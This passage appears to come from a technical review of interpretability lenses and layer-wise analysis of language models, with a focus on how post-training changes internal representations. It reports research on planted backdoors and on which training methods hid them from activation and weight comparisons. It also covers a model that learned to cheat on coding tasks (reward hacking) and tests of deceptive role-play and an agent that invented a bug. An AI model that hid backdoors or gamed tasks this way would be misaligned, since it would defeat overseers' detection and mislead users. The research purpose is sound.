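The difference matters for the earlier prompt about the capital of France, where a tuned lens can decode "Paris" too soon. A small push along the model's "France" direction leads to "Paris" only in prompts that call for the capital. Over a thousand ordinary texts, it should more often lead to words like "France" and "French", so averaging favours the concept that is already there. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, offers another reason. Regression picks up everything that tends to follow from a concept, including what later layers compute from it, while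 an infinitesimal change is too small to set off that further processing.

Tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 support this. One prompt had the answer "red" and required Mars as an unstated intermediate step. The J-lens decoded "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively later layers, while the tuned lens decoded "red" from a relative depth of 0.38 onward. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but it decoded only word fragments before a relative depth of 0.58. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the comparison on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The J-lens recovered the most concepts in every set, and the tuned lens did worst.

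The ranking reverses when the lenses are judged on how closely they match the model's own next-token predictions. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worst through most of the network, behind even the logit lens. In roughly the first third of the layers, though, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from its offset, which is the same for every input.

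The J-lens also gives every token a direction at each layer, which researchers can use to change the model's internal state. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens decoded "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the state's "spider" component for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps changed Sonnet 4.5's answer to the matching new one on 70 percent of 50 two-step prompts.

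The most convincing test of whether the J-lens can locate a computation uses arithmetic. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Claude Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. In the J-lens, 21 reached first place at a relative depth of about 0.71, 42 at about 0.79, and 49 only in the final layers. The team then altered each number at one layer at a time, using differences between average states instead of J-lens directions. Altering a number changed the answer only around the depth where that number had reached first place. On this prompt, the lens identified the depths at which the model used each number.

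### Three bands of depth

In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readings fall into three bands. In roughly the first third of the layers, they are mostly noise. The decoded tokens almost never match the model's next token, and the scores hardly favour any words over the rest. From a relative depth of about 0.38 to 0.92, the readings show concepts that often persist over several neighbouring positions. In the last few layers, they switch to the token the model is about to produce.

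One prompt told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens decoded "fruit", "thinking" and "orange" in the middle layers, and "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers.

Gurnee and colleagues call the middle band the workspace, after a theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses that comparison. Researchers can study the band without settling whether the comparison holds.

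The noise in the early layers could come from the lens itself, since an averaged linear map is likely to be least accurate far from the output. The team therefore ran one test without the lens. They fed the model a blend of two country names, varied the proportions, and measured where the resulting state lay between the states for the two pure names. In early layers, it moved smoothly with the proportions. From a depth of about 0.38 onward, it stayed close to the state for one name or the other and switched abruptly between them. So the model's processing changes at about that depth, although this doesn't prove that earlier layers contain nothing the model could put into words.

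The exact boundaries may not apply to other models. The outside reviewer and two junior researchers found similar but less distinct bands in Qwen 3.6 27B, where the middle band looked more like two or three overlapping ones. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies the 38-to-92-percent range to another model. Borrowing the range keeps the choice of layers independent of the paper's own results, but it assumes the two models are organised alike.

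Even in the middle band, the few dozen J-lens token directions active at any one position account for at most 10 percent of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's residual stream. Training could therefore change a layer's states a great deal without changing the words the lens decodes.

### The Assistant's reactions in the user's message

Post-training teaches a model to speak as a particular character, the Assistant. Gurnee and colleagues gave the same prompts to a post-trained model and its base model to see what this training changes inside the model. They used examples in which the two models replied similarly.

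In one example, a user says they took Tylenol, either 1,000 mg (a standard dose) or 8,000 mg (a dangerous overdose), and that the pain is gone. The researchers applied the lens at a relative depth of 0.58 to the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", which comes before the user has asked for anything. The post-trained model's readings were "safely", "safe" and "maximum" for the standard dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. The base model's readings were "pain", "now" and "feels" in both cases.

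Three small sets of prompts tested whether this holds more generally:

| What the user writes | Prompts | Words the researchers looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a bereavement while asking something practical | 9 | "sorry", "loss", "grief", "sympathy" |
| Describes a hazard without noticing it, such as sanding old paint without a respirator | 10 | "danger", "unsafe", "warning", "toxic" |
| Asks the model to think of an item and not reveal it yet | 7 | the item the model later named |

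At each token, the team took the median rank of these words across the middle band, then recorded the best of these medians in the user's message and the best in the reply. The words ranked at or near the top in both models during the reply, but during the user's message they tended to do so only in the post-trained model.

Other differences concerned the Assistant's own behaviour. When Sonnet 4.5 played another character, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high at the token that opens its turn. Neither word ever ranked high in the base model on the same transcripts. In another test, the researchers told both models not to think about something while copying a sentence. Both models copied the sentence perfectly, and the forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the lens for both. Words beginning with "fail" appeared on 93 percent of trials in the post-trained model and 17 percent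 in the base model, while "damn" appeared on 82 percent and 30 percent, respectively. The paper tentatively interprets these words as the model registering its own failure, but the instruction alone might produce them.

The clearest change is that the post-trained model represents the reaction earlier in the text, though both models represent it in the middle band at some point. A study that decoded only the first token of the reply would miss this, which is a serious risk for work on refusals. The measurements are medians over the whole band, so they don't show at which layer within it a reaction first appears. They also don't identify the weights that training changed, and they come from 26 prompts and one pair of models. Safety training is not the only possible cause of the change. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model no longer needs to predict the user's next word,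 which would leave room to represent the Assistant's reactions at the user's tokens.

A second experiment followed one model through several stages of training. Its developers fine-tuned it on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments, where it learned to cheat, and then gave it safety training. On ordinary coding requests, the J-lens decoded words like "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the reply. These words were already common after the fine-tuning. They became more common after reinforcement learning and less common, though still present, after safety training. They were essentially absent in a comparison model trained without the documents or the reinforcement learning. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would not have shown that the words became common before reinforcement learning, or that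 safety training partly reduced them.

### Which model the lens comes from

A J-lens includes the effects of all the layers after the one it decodes, so fitting it on the base model instead of the aligned model can change what it decodes. In the second version of the toy network, where training also adds the rule in layer 4, the base model's third coordinate has no effect on "Sorry". A lens fitted on the base model therefore decodes "Sure" from the trained model's layer 2, while a lens fitted on the trained model decodes "Sorry" from the same state.

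Papers differ on which model they fit the lens to. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) fits one lens per base model and applies it to the models fine-tuned from it, using each model's own unembedding. *Silent Dissent* (2026) refitted the lens for an instruction-tuned Gemma model because the public lens came from the base model, and kept the base lens for a second reading. Using both lenses is better for locating where training acted, because a difference that appears under only one may depend on changes in later layers.

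Petrowitsch and colleagues applied the lens directly to weight changes. They planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on, in Qwen3.5-4B. For each layer, they subtracted the base weights from the fine-tuned ones, extracted the main directions in which the difference writes to the residual stream, and decoded those directions into tokens. Their best decoder was the J++-lens, a refinement that averages the Jacobian separately over eight clusters of similar states and weights the clusters by how well they reveal known intermediate steps. It placed a word naming the backdoor among the top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings and ranked the word higher than the logit lens did in all 12.

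Training a backdoored model to behave like its base on ordinary text largely hid the backdoor from comparisons of activations and outputs, but not from the weight comparison. Training only the layers that read the residual stream largely hid it from the weight comparison, but not from the other two. The team also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, which showed that two apparent detections were false, including one where the decoded words were about refusal. Anyone who finds refusal words in the difference between two checkpoints therefore needs the same kind of control.

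### Counterfactual reflection training

If a model's silent reasoning uses concepts it could put into words, training what it would say when asked to reflect should also change how it behaves without being asked. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran the model on ten thousand tasks, cut each transcript off at a random turn and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model then wrote a reflection with the help of twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The team then fine-tuned the model to produce the reflection without the principles. Only the reflection counted towards the training loss, so the model never trained on examples of better behaviour in the task itself.

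The evaluations contained no reflection questions. In one, the model had to summarise its progress after a transcript in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. The other gave it professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive the user. A grader scored each answer from 0 (honest) to 1 (deceptive). The J-lens showed that words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" had become more active in the middle band, so the team removed the directions of 176 such words for the first test and 63 for the second:

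| | Invented bug | Deceptive role |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Before training, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After training, directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Removing the directions undid about five sixths of the improvement on the invented-bug test and left the untrained model's score unchanged. The deception result is weaker than it looks, because removal also made the untrained model more deceptive, and the gap between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25.

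The outside reviewer has a general worry that when a model writes freely while researchers suppress certain directions, the intervention may simply stop it from writing particular words, whose absence then changes what it does next. Here, removing "honestly" could make an honest admission harder to write, whatever the model had concluded. The untrained model's steady score counts against this explanation on the first test but not on the second. Because the team removed the directions throughout the middle band, the result also doesn't show which layer is responsible for the benefit.

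### Patchscopes

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model itself to decode a hidden state. The method runs the model on a source prompt and saves its state at one layer and token. It then runs the model on a second prompt, replaces the state of a placeholder token with the saved one, and lets the model continue the text. The second prompt might be "cat→cat; sun→sun; ?", which makes the model likely to repeat whatever the inserted state represents. It can also ask for a description, in which case the output is a phrase or sentence instead of a ranked list of tokens.

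Like the OCA lens, Patchscopes cuts the state off from its original prompt and uses the model's own remaining layers. On four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, the repetition prompt recovered the model's eventual next token better than the logit lens from layer 10 onward. It also beat a version of the tuned lens fitted by linear regression. The descriptive prompts showed the state changing gradually across layers. At the last token of "Alexander the Great", successive layers produced descriptions of Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

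However, the second run can add information. Inserting a state that represents France into "The capital of ? is" may produce "Paris" even if the state contained nothing about Paris. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the information can be decoded from the state with the help of the later layers. As with tuned lenses, a comparison of a base model and an aligned model should use the same decoder for both.

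In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Patchscope and logit lens estimates of whether a model had already settled on its final answer at each step of its written reasoning. The two methods agreed on 75.6 percent of steps at middle depth and 74.7 percent at the final layer. Only the logit lens detected a settled answer on 0.0 and 1.5 percent of steps, respectively, so nearly all the disagreements were steps where only the Patchscope detected one. Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is a conservative measure. However, the same pattern would arise if the model sometimes computed the answer during the Patchscope's second run. That possibility also limits the Patchscope's use as a check on wrong answers that a lens decodes from the middle layers.

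### Criticism and replications

The J-lens has directions only for single tokens, so it decodes "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", and a reader has to recognise "prompt" and "injection" as one idea. A list of words also doesn't show how they relate. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to several different thoughts. Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 whole words, using the average state just before the model would output each one. It handled long words about as well as short ones, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes decoded the answer instead of the intermediate steps.

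A second limitation is that the lens is linear. It uses one matrix to approximate all the remaining layers in every context. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), this favours directions whose effects grow across layers and stay consistent across positions and contexts. A change that matters only for a narrow class of requests might therefore be hard to detect. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, find that the matrix mostly reflects effects on a few nearby positions rather than much later ones. The approximation can also fail altogether. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which studied models that run the same layers repeatedly, a lens aimed at the final state gave no usable readings, but lenses aimed at other states did.

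The lens can also miss information the model uses. When Claude continued a passage with fixed line widths, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, yet no character counts appeared in the J-lens, though they did when the researchers asked for the count. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that well-practised behaviour can bypass the concepts the lens decodes, and warn that this could include misaligned behaviour. A heavily trained refusal might bypass them too.

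The outside reviewer was persuaded that models store intermediate concepts in a form the J-lens can partly decode, but expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives. In the reviewer's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens fitted on 25 prompts, the multilingual and misspelling tests worked, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of setup mistakes or because the model was weaker. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, which the reviewer attributes to the questions being too easy. The arithmetic failure matters most here because arithmetic provided the best evidence that the lens finds the right depth.

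In a comment on the review, a reader reported using a public J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a classifier based on word frequencies. This lead was smaller than the reader had required in advance. The comment supports the reviewer's view that the lens is better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them.

The most negative result comes from an independent test on GPT-2, which measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model itself would predict next. The J-lens beat the logit lens at none of 11 layers in GPT-2 small and at 1 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, where the two median ranks were 221 and 220. Fitting the small model's lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made no real difference.

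Much of this is to be expected, since in the original paper the J-lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. But the J-lens also lost on a measure closer to its purpose, the probability it gave to the tokens one to five positions ahead. In GPT-2 medium, the gap was wider for the more distant tokens than for the nearest one. Gurnee and colleagues studied mostly large models and leave open whether small ones have a comparable middle band. Testing this would require giving GPT-2 problems it can solve in two steps and checking whether the J-lens decodes the unstated first step.

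## Stages of processing from first layer to last

All the lenses show predictions forming over many layers, but they don't show how the layers divide the work. One view is iterative refinement, in which the residual stream already contains a rough prediction and each layer makes a small correction to it. The other is a pipeline, in which each layer does a different job that depends on the results of earlier layers. If layers mostly refine, alignment training that puts a correction at layer 20 could have achieved much the same at layer 18 or 22. In a pipeline, the depth of a change would indicate which job the training altered.

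### Deleting and swapping layers

Researchers test the two views by deleting a layer, so that the stream passes through unchanged, or by running two neighbouring layers in the opposite order. A strict pipeline should fail either way. Under refinement, deletion should cost one small correction, and a swap should cost even less. To see why, write $f_\ell(h)$ for the update that layer $\ell$ computes from a stream $h$, and $Df_\ell$ for its Jacobian. If the updates are small, layers 1 and 2 in their normal order together add approximately

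$$f_1(h) + f_2(h) + Df_2(h)\,f_1(h),$$

and in the opposite order they add

$$f_1(h) + f_2(h) + Df_1(h)\,f_2(h).$$

Both orders of the two layers keep the two main updates. They differ only in the last term, which is one layer's response to the update the other has just made.

If swapping two neighbouring layers does no harm, those two layers barely depend on each other, but the network can still contain a pipeline. In the four-layer toy network, refusal is a two-step pipeline in which layer 2 writes the third coordinate and layer 4 turns it into "Sorry". Swapping any two neighbouring layers leaves the output unchanged because layer 4 still runs after layer 2. Only deleting layer 2 or layer 4 flips the answer.

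Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tried both interventions on every layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. The altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top-1 accuracy without retraining. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, the version published at NeurIPS in 2025, gives the same range.

That range can't apply to every layer, because deleting or moving the first one ruined the predictions of every model. In some models, swapping the last two layers did similar damage. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little damage, and swapping did less than deleting, as expected from refinement.

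The result also depends on the task. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, note that studies that delete or swap layers repeatedly find models much less robust on mathematics. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found that transformers for tabular data also build their predictions incrementally but are considerably more sensitive to swaps than language models.

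A transformer can learn something close to a true pipeline. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) describes small transformers trained on artificial grammars. When the number of layers matched the number of levels in the grammar, the ideal prediction for stage $k$ of the computation could be decoded right after layer $k$.

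Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of seven major open models, which is another problem for simple refinement. Deleting a layer that writes a lot may do little harm if the next layer normally cancels part of what it writes. For the same reason, a difference between a base and an aligned model could appear at one layer and partly vanish at the next.

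### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues also compared the layers' outputs and found blocks of neighbouring layers with similar outputs. They proposed four stages, each several layers long, based on these blocks and on the fragility of the first and last layers and the robustness of the middle ones. They looked for evidence of these stages in 16 models from five families.

The earliest stage has been called detokenization because it combines fragments into words and names. Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens in the early layers and becomes less local in deeper ones. In Pythia 2.8B, one attention head in layer 2 carries information from the earlier fragments of a word to its last fragment, but doesn't do this for tokens that don't form a word. Csordás and colleagues object that a decline in attention to nearby tokens doesn't show that the model has finished gathering context, because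 it may still be gathering context from further away.

The next stage is feature engineering, in which the model builds a representation of the text's meaning but does not yet strongly favor one next token. Lad and colleagues trained classifiers on each layer's states to tell whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers but stayed below about 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The entropy of the logit lens predictions remained high in these layers.

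From about the midpoint, the entropy falls and the decoded predictions approach the final one. Lad and colleagues call this stage prediction ensembling, because the model seems to combine next-token predictions from many neurons. They identified these "prediction neurons" from the weights alone, by multiplying each MLP neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's score. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and they start to appear around the midpoint.

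In the final stage, called residual sharpening, "suppression neurons" that strongly lower the scores of a few tokens outnumber the prediction neurons. The MLP blocks also write larger updates. The team took blocks of five layers and ran the model with each layer in the block repeated once. Repeating layers from the second half of the model made the final predictions more confident, and repeating those at 80 to 90 percent of the depth also improved benchmark scores.

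The midpoint boundary is less certain than it looks because both measurements behind it use the raw unembedding. The apparent start of prediction could partly be the depth at which the model's coordinates start to match those of the unembedding. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as approximate, and add that stages can overlap within a layer and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

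### Other ways to divide the layers

Csordás and colleagues studied mainly Llama 3.1 70B and found one sharp change, near the middle. Layers in the first half change the residual stream by a fairly constant proportion of its size. The proportion then drops and recovers only in the last few layers. The cosine between a layer's update and the stream also changes sign near the middle. Most earlier updates point partly against the stream, which suggests that they erase some of its content, while later updates point partly along the stream, which suggests that they strengthen what is already there.

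The team also skipped layers at the earlier tokens of a text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. But second-half layers mattered as much as earlier ones for the prediction made at the same position. The second half therefore seems to refine the current prediction and compute little that later tokens use. Most of these measurements come from only ten maths problems.

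*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applies tuned lenses to four models and describes their processing as guessing, then refining. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75 percent of the top predictions at the first layer but 33 percent at the last. Later layers replaced about 80 percent of those early guesses.

Whether the model really "guesses" is less clear. When a tuned lens has little information, its best prediction is a common token. That would fit the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the tuned lens's early advantage came mostly from its fixed offset. Gupta and colleagues retrained a lens with a thousand times fewer updates for the most common token, and that token still dominated the early-layer predictions. This makes bias from the lens's training data a less likely explanation, but the early "guesses" may still mean only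 that the state holds little information about the next token.

Their multiple-choice experiment is stronger because it includes a test that doesn't depend on a lens. The lens showed the valid options reaching the top ranks in the first half of the model and the choice between them happening later. To check this, they inserted a state from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" into a run on a question with the answers A to D. Pythia-6.9B still answered with one of the four letters when they inserted the state at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it at a late one.

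Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, measured the layer at which a hidden state stops resembling the input token and starts resembling the next one. In Gemma-2-2B, this happened around layer 17 of 26. In one example, the state at the word "musical" still decoded to "musical" at layer 20, then to "instrument" from layer 21, though the actual next word was "chord". For many other tokens, the logit lens decoded nothing meaningful across a long stretch of middle layers. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed similar shifts at other depths.

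A tuned lens decodes much more from that middle stretch. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, but studied the lens matrices as well as the decoded tokens. For each layer, they found the directions of the stream that the lens corrects most and measured how similar these were to the next layer's. The similarity rises, levels off and falls, which gives three phases:

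- In "seeding", the updates add many new directions to the stream, and the lens's top guess matches the final token at 20 percent of positions at the start and 35 percent at the end.
- In "hoisting", the number of directions in use stays stable while one candidate gains on the others.
- In "focal convergence", large updates along few directions move the winner into the unembedding's coordinates, and the logit lens finally begins to decode it.

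This supports the suspicion about the midpoint boundary. In these models, the final token becomes steadily more decodable from the earliest layers onward, although the logit lens detects very little of this until the last phase. But the study is correlational, and a tuned lens can itself perform some of the missing computation.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed a separate Jacobian for each layer, whereas the J-lens covers all the remaining layers at once. One measure was the condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that a layer stretches a small change entering it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the condition number was about 1,000,000 in layers 0 to 4, between 100 and 1,000 in layers 5 to 19, and between 100,000 and 1,000,000 in layers 20 to 31.

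Another measure from the same matrices compares the directions a layer stretches most before and after they pass through it, and equals 1 if the layer doesn't turn them at all. It rose steadily from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29, with no such regimes, so early layers mostly rotate small changes and late layers mostly pass them on without turning them.

Other schemes name the stages differently. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' division into mixing, compression and refinement. Compression occurs when a few enormous values dominate the stream. The paper's looped models, which reuse their layers, do not consistently show compression, so prediction does not require it. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) proposes exploration, selection and refinement, but treats them as a coarse summary rather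 than as layers with fixed boundaries.

### How sharp the boundaries are

| Study | Models | What changes | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | 16 models | Logit lens predictions start to narrow | about 0.5 |
| Csordás and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Layers stop affecting later tokens | about 0.5 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 4 models | Valid options reach the top ranks | within the first half |
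| Lys and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | State resembles the next token more than the input | about 0.65 |
| Lombardo and colleagues | 8 models | Lens directions stabilise, then change again | 0.20 and 0.79 on average |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | Llama 3.1 8B | Condition number falls, then rises | about 0.16 and 0.62 |

The middle band of the J-lens in Sonnet 4.5, from 0.38 to 0.92, matches none of these. The spread comes partly from using different models and partly from measuring different events. A state can come to resemble the next token long after the model has collected the likely candidates.

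Some boundaries between stages come partly from the method used to find them. Lombardo and colleagues assume two breakpoints, one in each half of the network. In its simplest form, their technique draws a straight line between the ends of each half of the curve and picks the point on the curve furthest from that line. This would produce two boundaries even if nothing changed abruptly. For example, applied to the smooth arch $\sin(\pi x)$ for $x$ from 0 to 1, it gives boundaries at 0.28 and 0.72.

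The last phase takes nearly the same number of layers in small and large models, and most of the extra layers in larger models are in the middle phase. A smooth arch that merely stretched to fit the network would not explain this, because every phase would grow in proportion to the number of layers. So there seems to be a distinct final process, even if it has no exact starting layer.

Fernando and Guitchounts also analysed OLMo 3 7B before any training, which provides a control. They conclude that the regimes at different depths are largely a product of the architecture, while training creates the gradient from rotation to near-symmetry. A boundary between regimes that is already present in the untrained network can't be evidence that the layers learned different roles.

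Averaging can also hide sharp changes. If each token switched abruptly but at a different depth, the average would still be a smooth curve. The depths do vary a lot. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, articles and similar words first reached the top rank around layer 5 of 32, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until nearly layer 20. For three-token facts in Pythia, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

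Csordás and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that harder maths problems or questions with more steps shift the computation to later layers. The two findings are compatible because Gupta and colleagues recorded when the eventual answer becomes decodable, whereas Csordás and colleagues measured how much each layer affects later computation. An easy token can rank first at layer 5 and still pass through the same layers as a hard one.

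### Whether post-training moves the stages

The most direct evidence comes from tests on maths problems. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) compared the base models of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with three further versions of each: one instruction-tuned, one trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, and one trained with RLVR. They set all the attention and MLP weights in one layer to zero, tested the model on maths problems, and restored the layer before moving on to the next.

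The same layers mattered in all four versions. Deleting layer 23 from Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 from Llama, cut accuracy the most, by 60 to 80 percent. The pattern held across difficulty levels and types of problem. On trivia questions, no middle layer stood out, and the largest drops were only 10 to 30 percent.

The damaged models still wrote fluently. Without layer 23, the Qwen base model correctly set up a word problem about reading speed, but divided 120 by 0.4 and got 2,400 instead of 300. In the instruction-tuned Llama, deleting only the MLP block of layer 18 did about as much harm as deleting the whole layer, while deleting only its attention block did very little harm.

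The versions received different prompts, including different instructions to reason step by step. This makes the comparison less controlled, but it would more likely create differences than hide them, so the agreement is convincing. The comparison covers only two model families of similar size.

Csordás and colleagues report that small transformers they trained from scratch on maths problems used more layers for later steps of a calculation. A pretrained Llama model that they fine-tuned mostly did not, which suggests that fine-tuning may not be enough to reorganise how a model uses its layers.

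Post-training may still have changed the critical layers. Deleting a layer shows only whether the model needs it, so layer 23 could have changed a great deal while remaining just as necessary. The base models could also already solve many of the mathematics problems, whereas a base model has much less of a refusal mechanism to preserve. In the toy network, deleting layer 2 has no effect before training but removes the refusal afterwards. An ablation study of refusal could therefore find new critical layers even if those for mathematics stayed the same.

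### Interpreting a change at a given depth

Comparing two models layer by layer assumes that a given layer, such as layer 20, does roughly the same job in both. If training only delayed the shift from input to output by two layers, the two trajectories would differ most around the shift, and a researcher could mistake the delay for a new computation there. The maths results make a large reorganisation less likely, but one can check for a delay directly by measuring where the shift occurs in both models on prompts they answer the same way.

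If the stages stay in the same layers, the depth of a change suggests its role. A change in the first few layers could alter how the model combines tokens, one in the middle could alter how it represents the request, and one near the end could alter which token it predicts. But the stages describe average behavior on ordinary text, and a specific skill may not follow them. Most schemes place layer 23 of Qwen, at a relative depth of about 0.82, in the stage where the model refines its prediction, yet without that layer the model could no longer do arithmetic reliably.

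Depth also affects how far a change can reach. If refusals work like the maths problems in Llama 3.1 70B, any information that the model stores at the user's tokens and uses in its reply should come mainly from the first half of the layers. The J-lens decoded a reaction to an overdose at the user's tokens at a relative depth of 0.58, just past the halfway point. Earlier layers may have written the reaction, since the stream retains it, or the reaction may have little influence on the reply. Changes in the second half can still strongly affect the reply by switching its first word, for example from "Sure" to "Sorry", because every later token depends on that word.

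Relative depth is only partly the right scale for comparing models of different sizes. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and the best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. But the last phase in Lombardo and colleagues' models takes nearly the same number of layers regardless of model size. If that phase took eight layers, it would begin at a relative depth of 0.71 in a 28-layer model and 0.88 in a 64-layer one. The number of layers remaining may therefore be a better scale for comparing changes near the output.

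## How much each layer changes in training

If post-training leaves the stages of processing mostly in the same layers, researchers can compare a base model with its aligned version layer by layer and measure how much they differ. Most such comparisons find the largest differences near the output. These differences do not establish that training acts there, because every measure leaves something out and late layers can change more for reasons unrelated to their role.

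### Four measures of change

The simplest measure compares weights. With $W_\ell$ for the weights of layer $\ell$ before training and $W'_\ell$ for the weights after it, the relative weight change is

$$r_\ell = \frac{\|W'_\ell - W_\ell\|_F}{\|W_\ell\|_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This ignores the direction of the change. A change that the layer's inputs never activate counts as much as one that alters every output.

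The other three measures compare states. Researchers run both models on the same $n$ texts and usually average the token vectors of each text, which gives a vector $x_i$ in the base model and $y_i$ in the trained one for each layer. Cosine similarity compares their directions:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i\cdot y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|}.$$

Cosine similarity ignores length, and a large component that both vectors share can keep it high. In the four-layer toy network, it is 1 after layer 1, then 0.71, 0.83 and 0.43. It rises at layer 3 because both models add 0.5 to the same coordinate. The difference between the two streams is the same as after layer 2, so the rise does not mean that training had less effect at layer 3.

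Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the texts lie relative to one another. With the vectors as rows of two matrices $X$ and $Y$, and the mean of each column subtracted, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

which runs from 0 to 1. Procrustes distance starts from the same centred matrices, scales both to the same size, rotates (or reflects) one to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures what is left:

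$$\min_{R^\top R=I}\left\|\frac{X}{\|X\|_F}-\frac{Y}{\|Y\|_F}R\right\|_F .$$

It runs from 0 to $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41.

CKA and Procrustes distance both ignore rotation, overall scale and any shift common to all texts. This is useful for comparing networks with unrelated coordinates. But a base model and its aligned version share coordinates, so a rotation, rescaling or common shift between them can be a real effect of training. If training shifted the activations for every prompt by the same vector, one that makes "Sorry" more likely, the model might refuse everything, yet CKA would stay at 1 and Procrustes distance at 0.

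CKA also depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. Suppose the states vary along two directions, ten times as widely along one as the other, and training replaces everything along the weaker direction with unrelated content. CKA is then 0.9999, while Procrustes distance is 0.14. All three state measures usually average over tokens, so they can miss a change confined to the few positions where a refusal begins.

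### Late changes after supervised fine-tuning

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* applies these state measures to base and SFT checkpoints of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The paper uses these two families because both have SFT versions without later preference training, so the comparison isolates the effect of SFT better than most do.

In the 32-billion-parameter model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. This drop is steep but not large, since 0.94 still means very similar states. The distance between the two models' average states was below 1 for most of the depth and rose above 12 in the last five layers. This jump needs to be corrected for the size of the states, which grows sharply over roughly the last fifth of the layers in both models, so the same proportional change produces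 a larger distance. Growth can't fully explain the jump, because cosine similarity, which ignores size, also fell.

The paper reports weight changes from a separate experiment in which the models were trained further on another dataset. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the change per layer was about 0.05 in the early layers and rose after the midpoint to just over 0.10 in the last one. These are absolute changes in the attention matrices, so they exclude the MLP weights and don't adjust for layers whose weights started out larger. Across layers, weight change and cosine similarity had a correlation of −0.79. Any two quantities that trend with depth will correlate, so this is weak evidence that the weight changes in a layer cause the state changes there.

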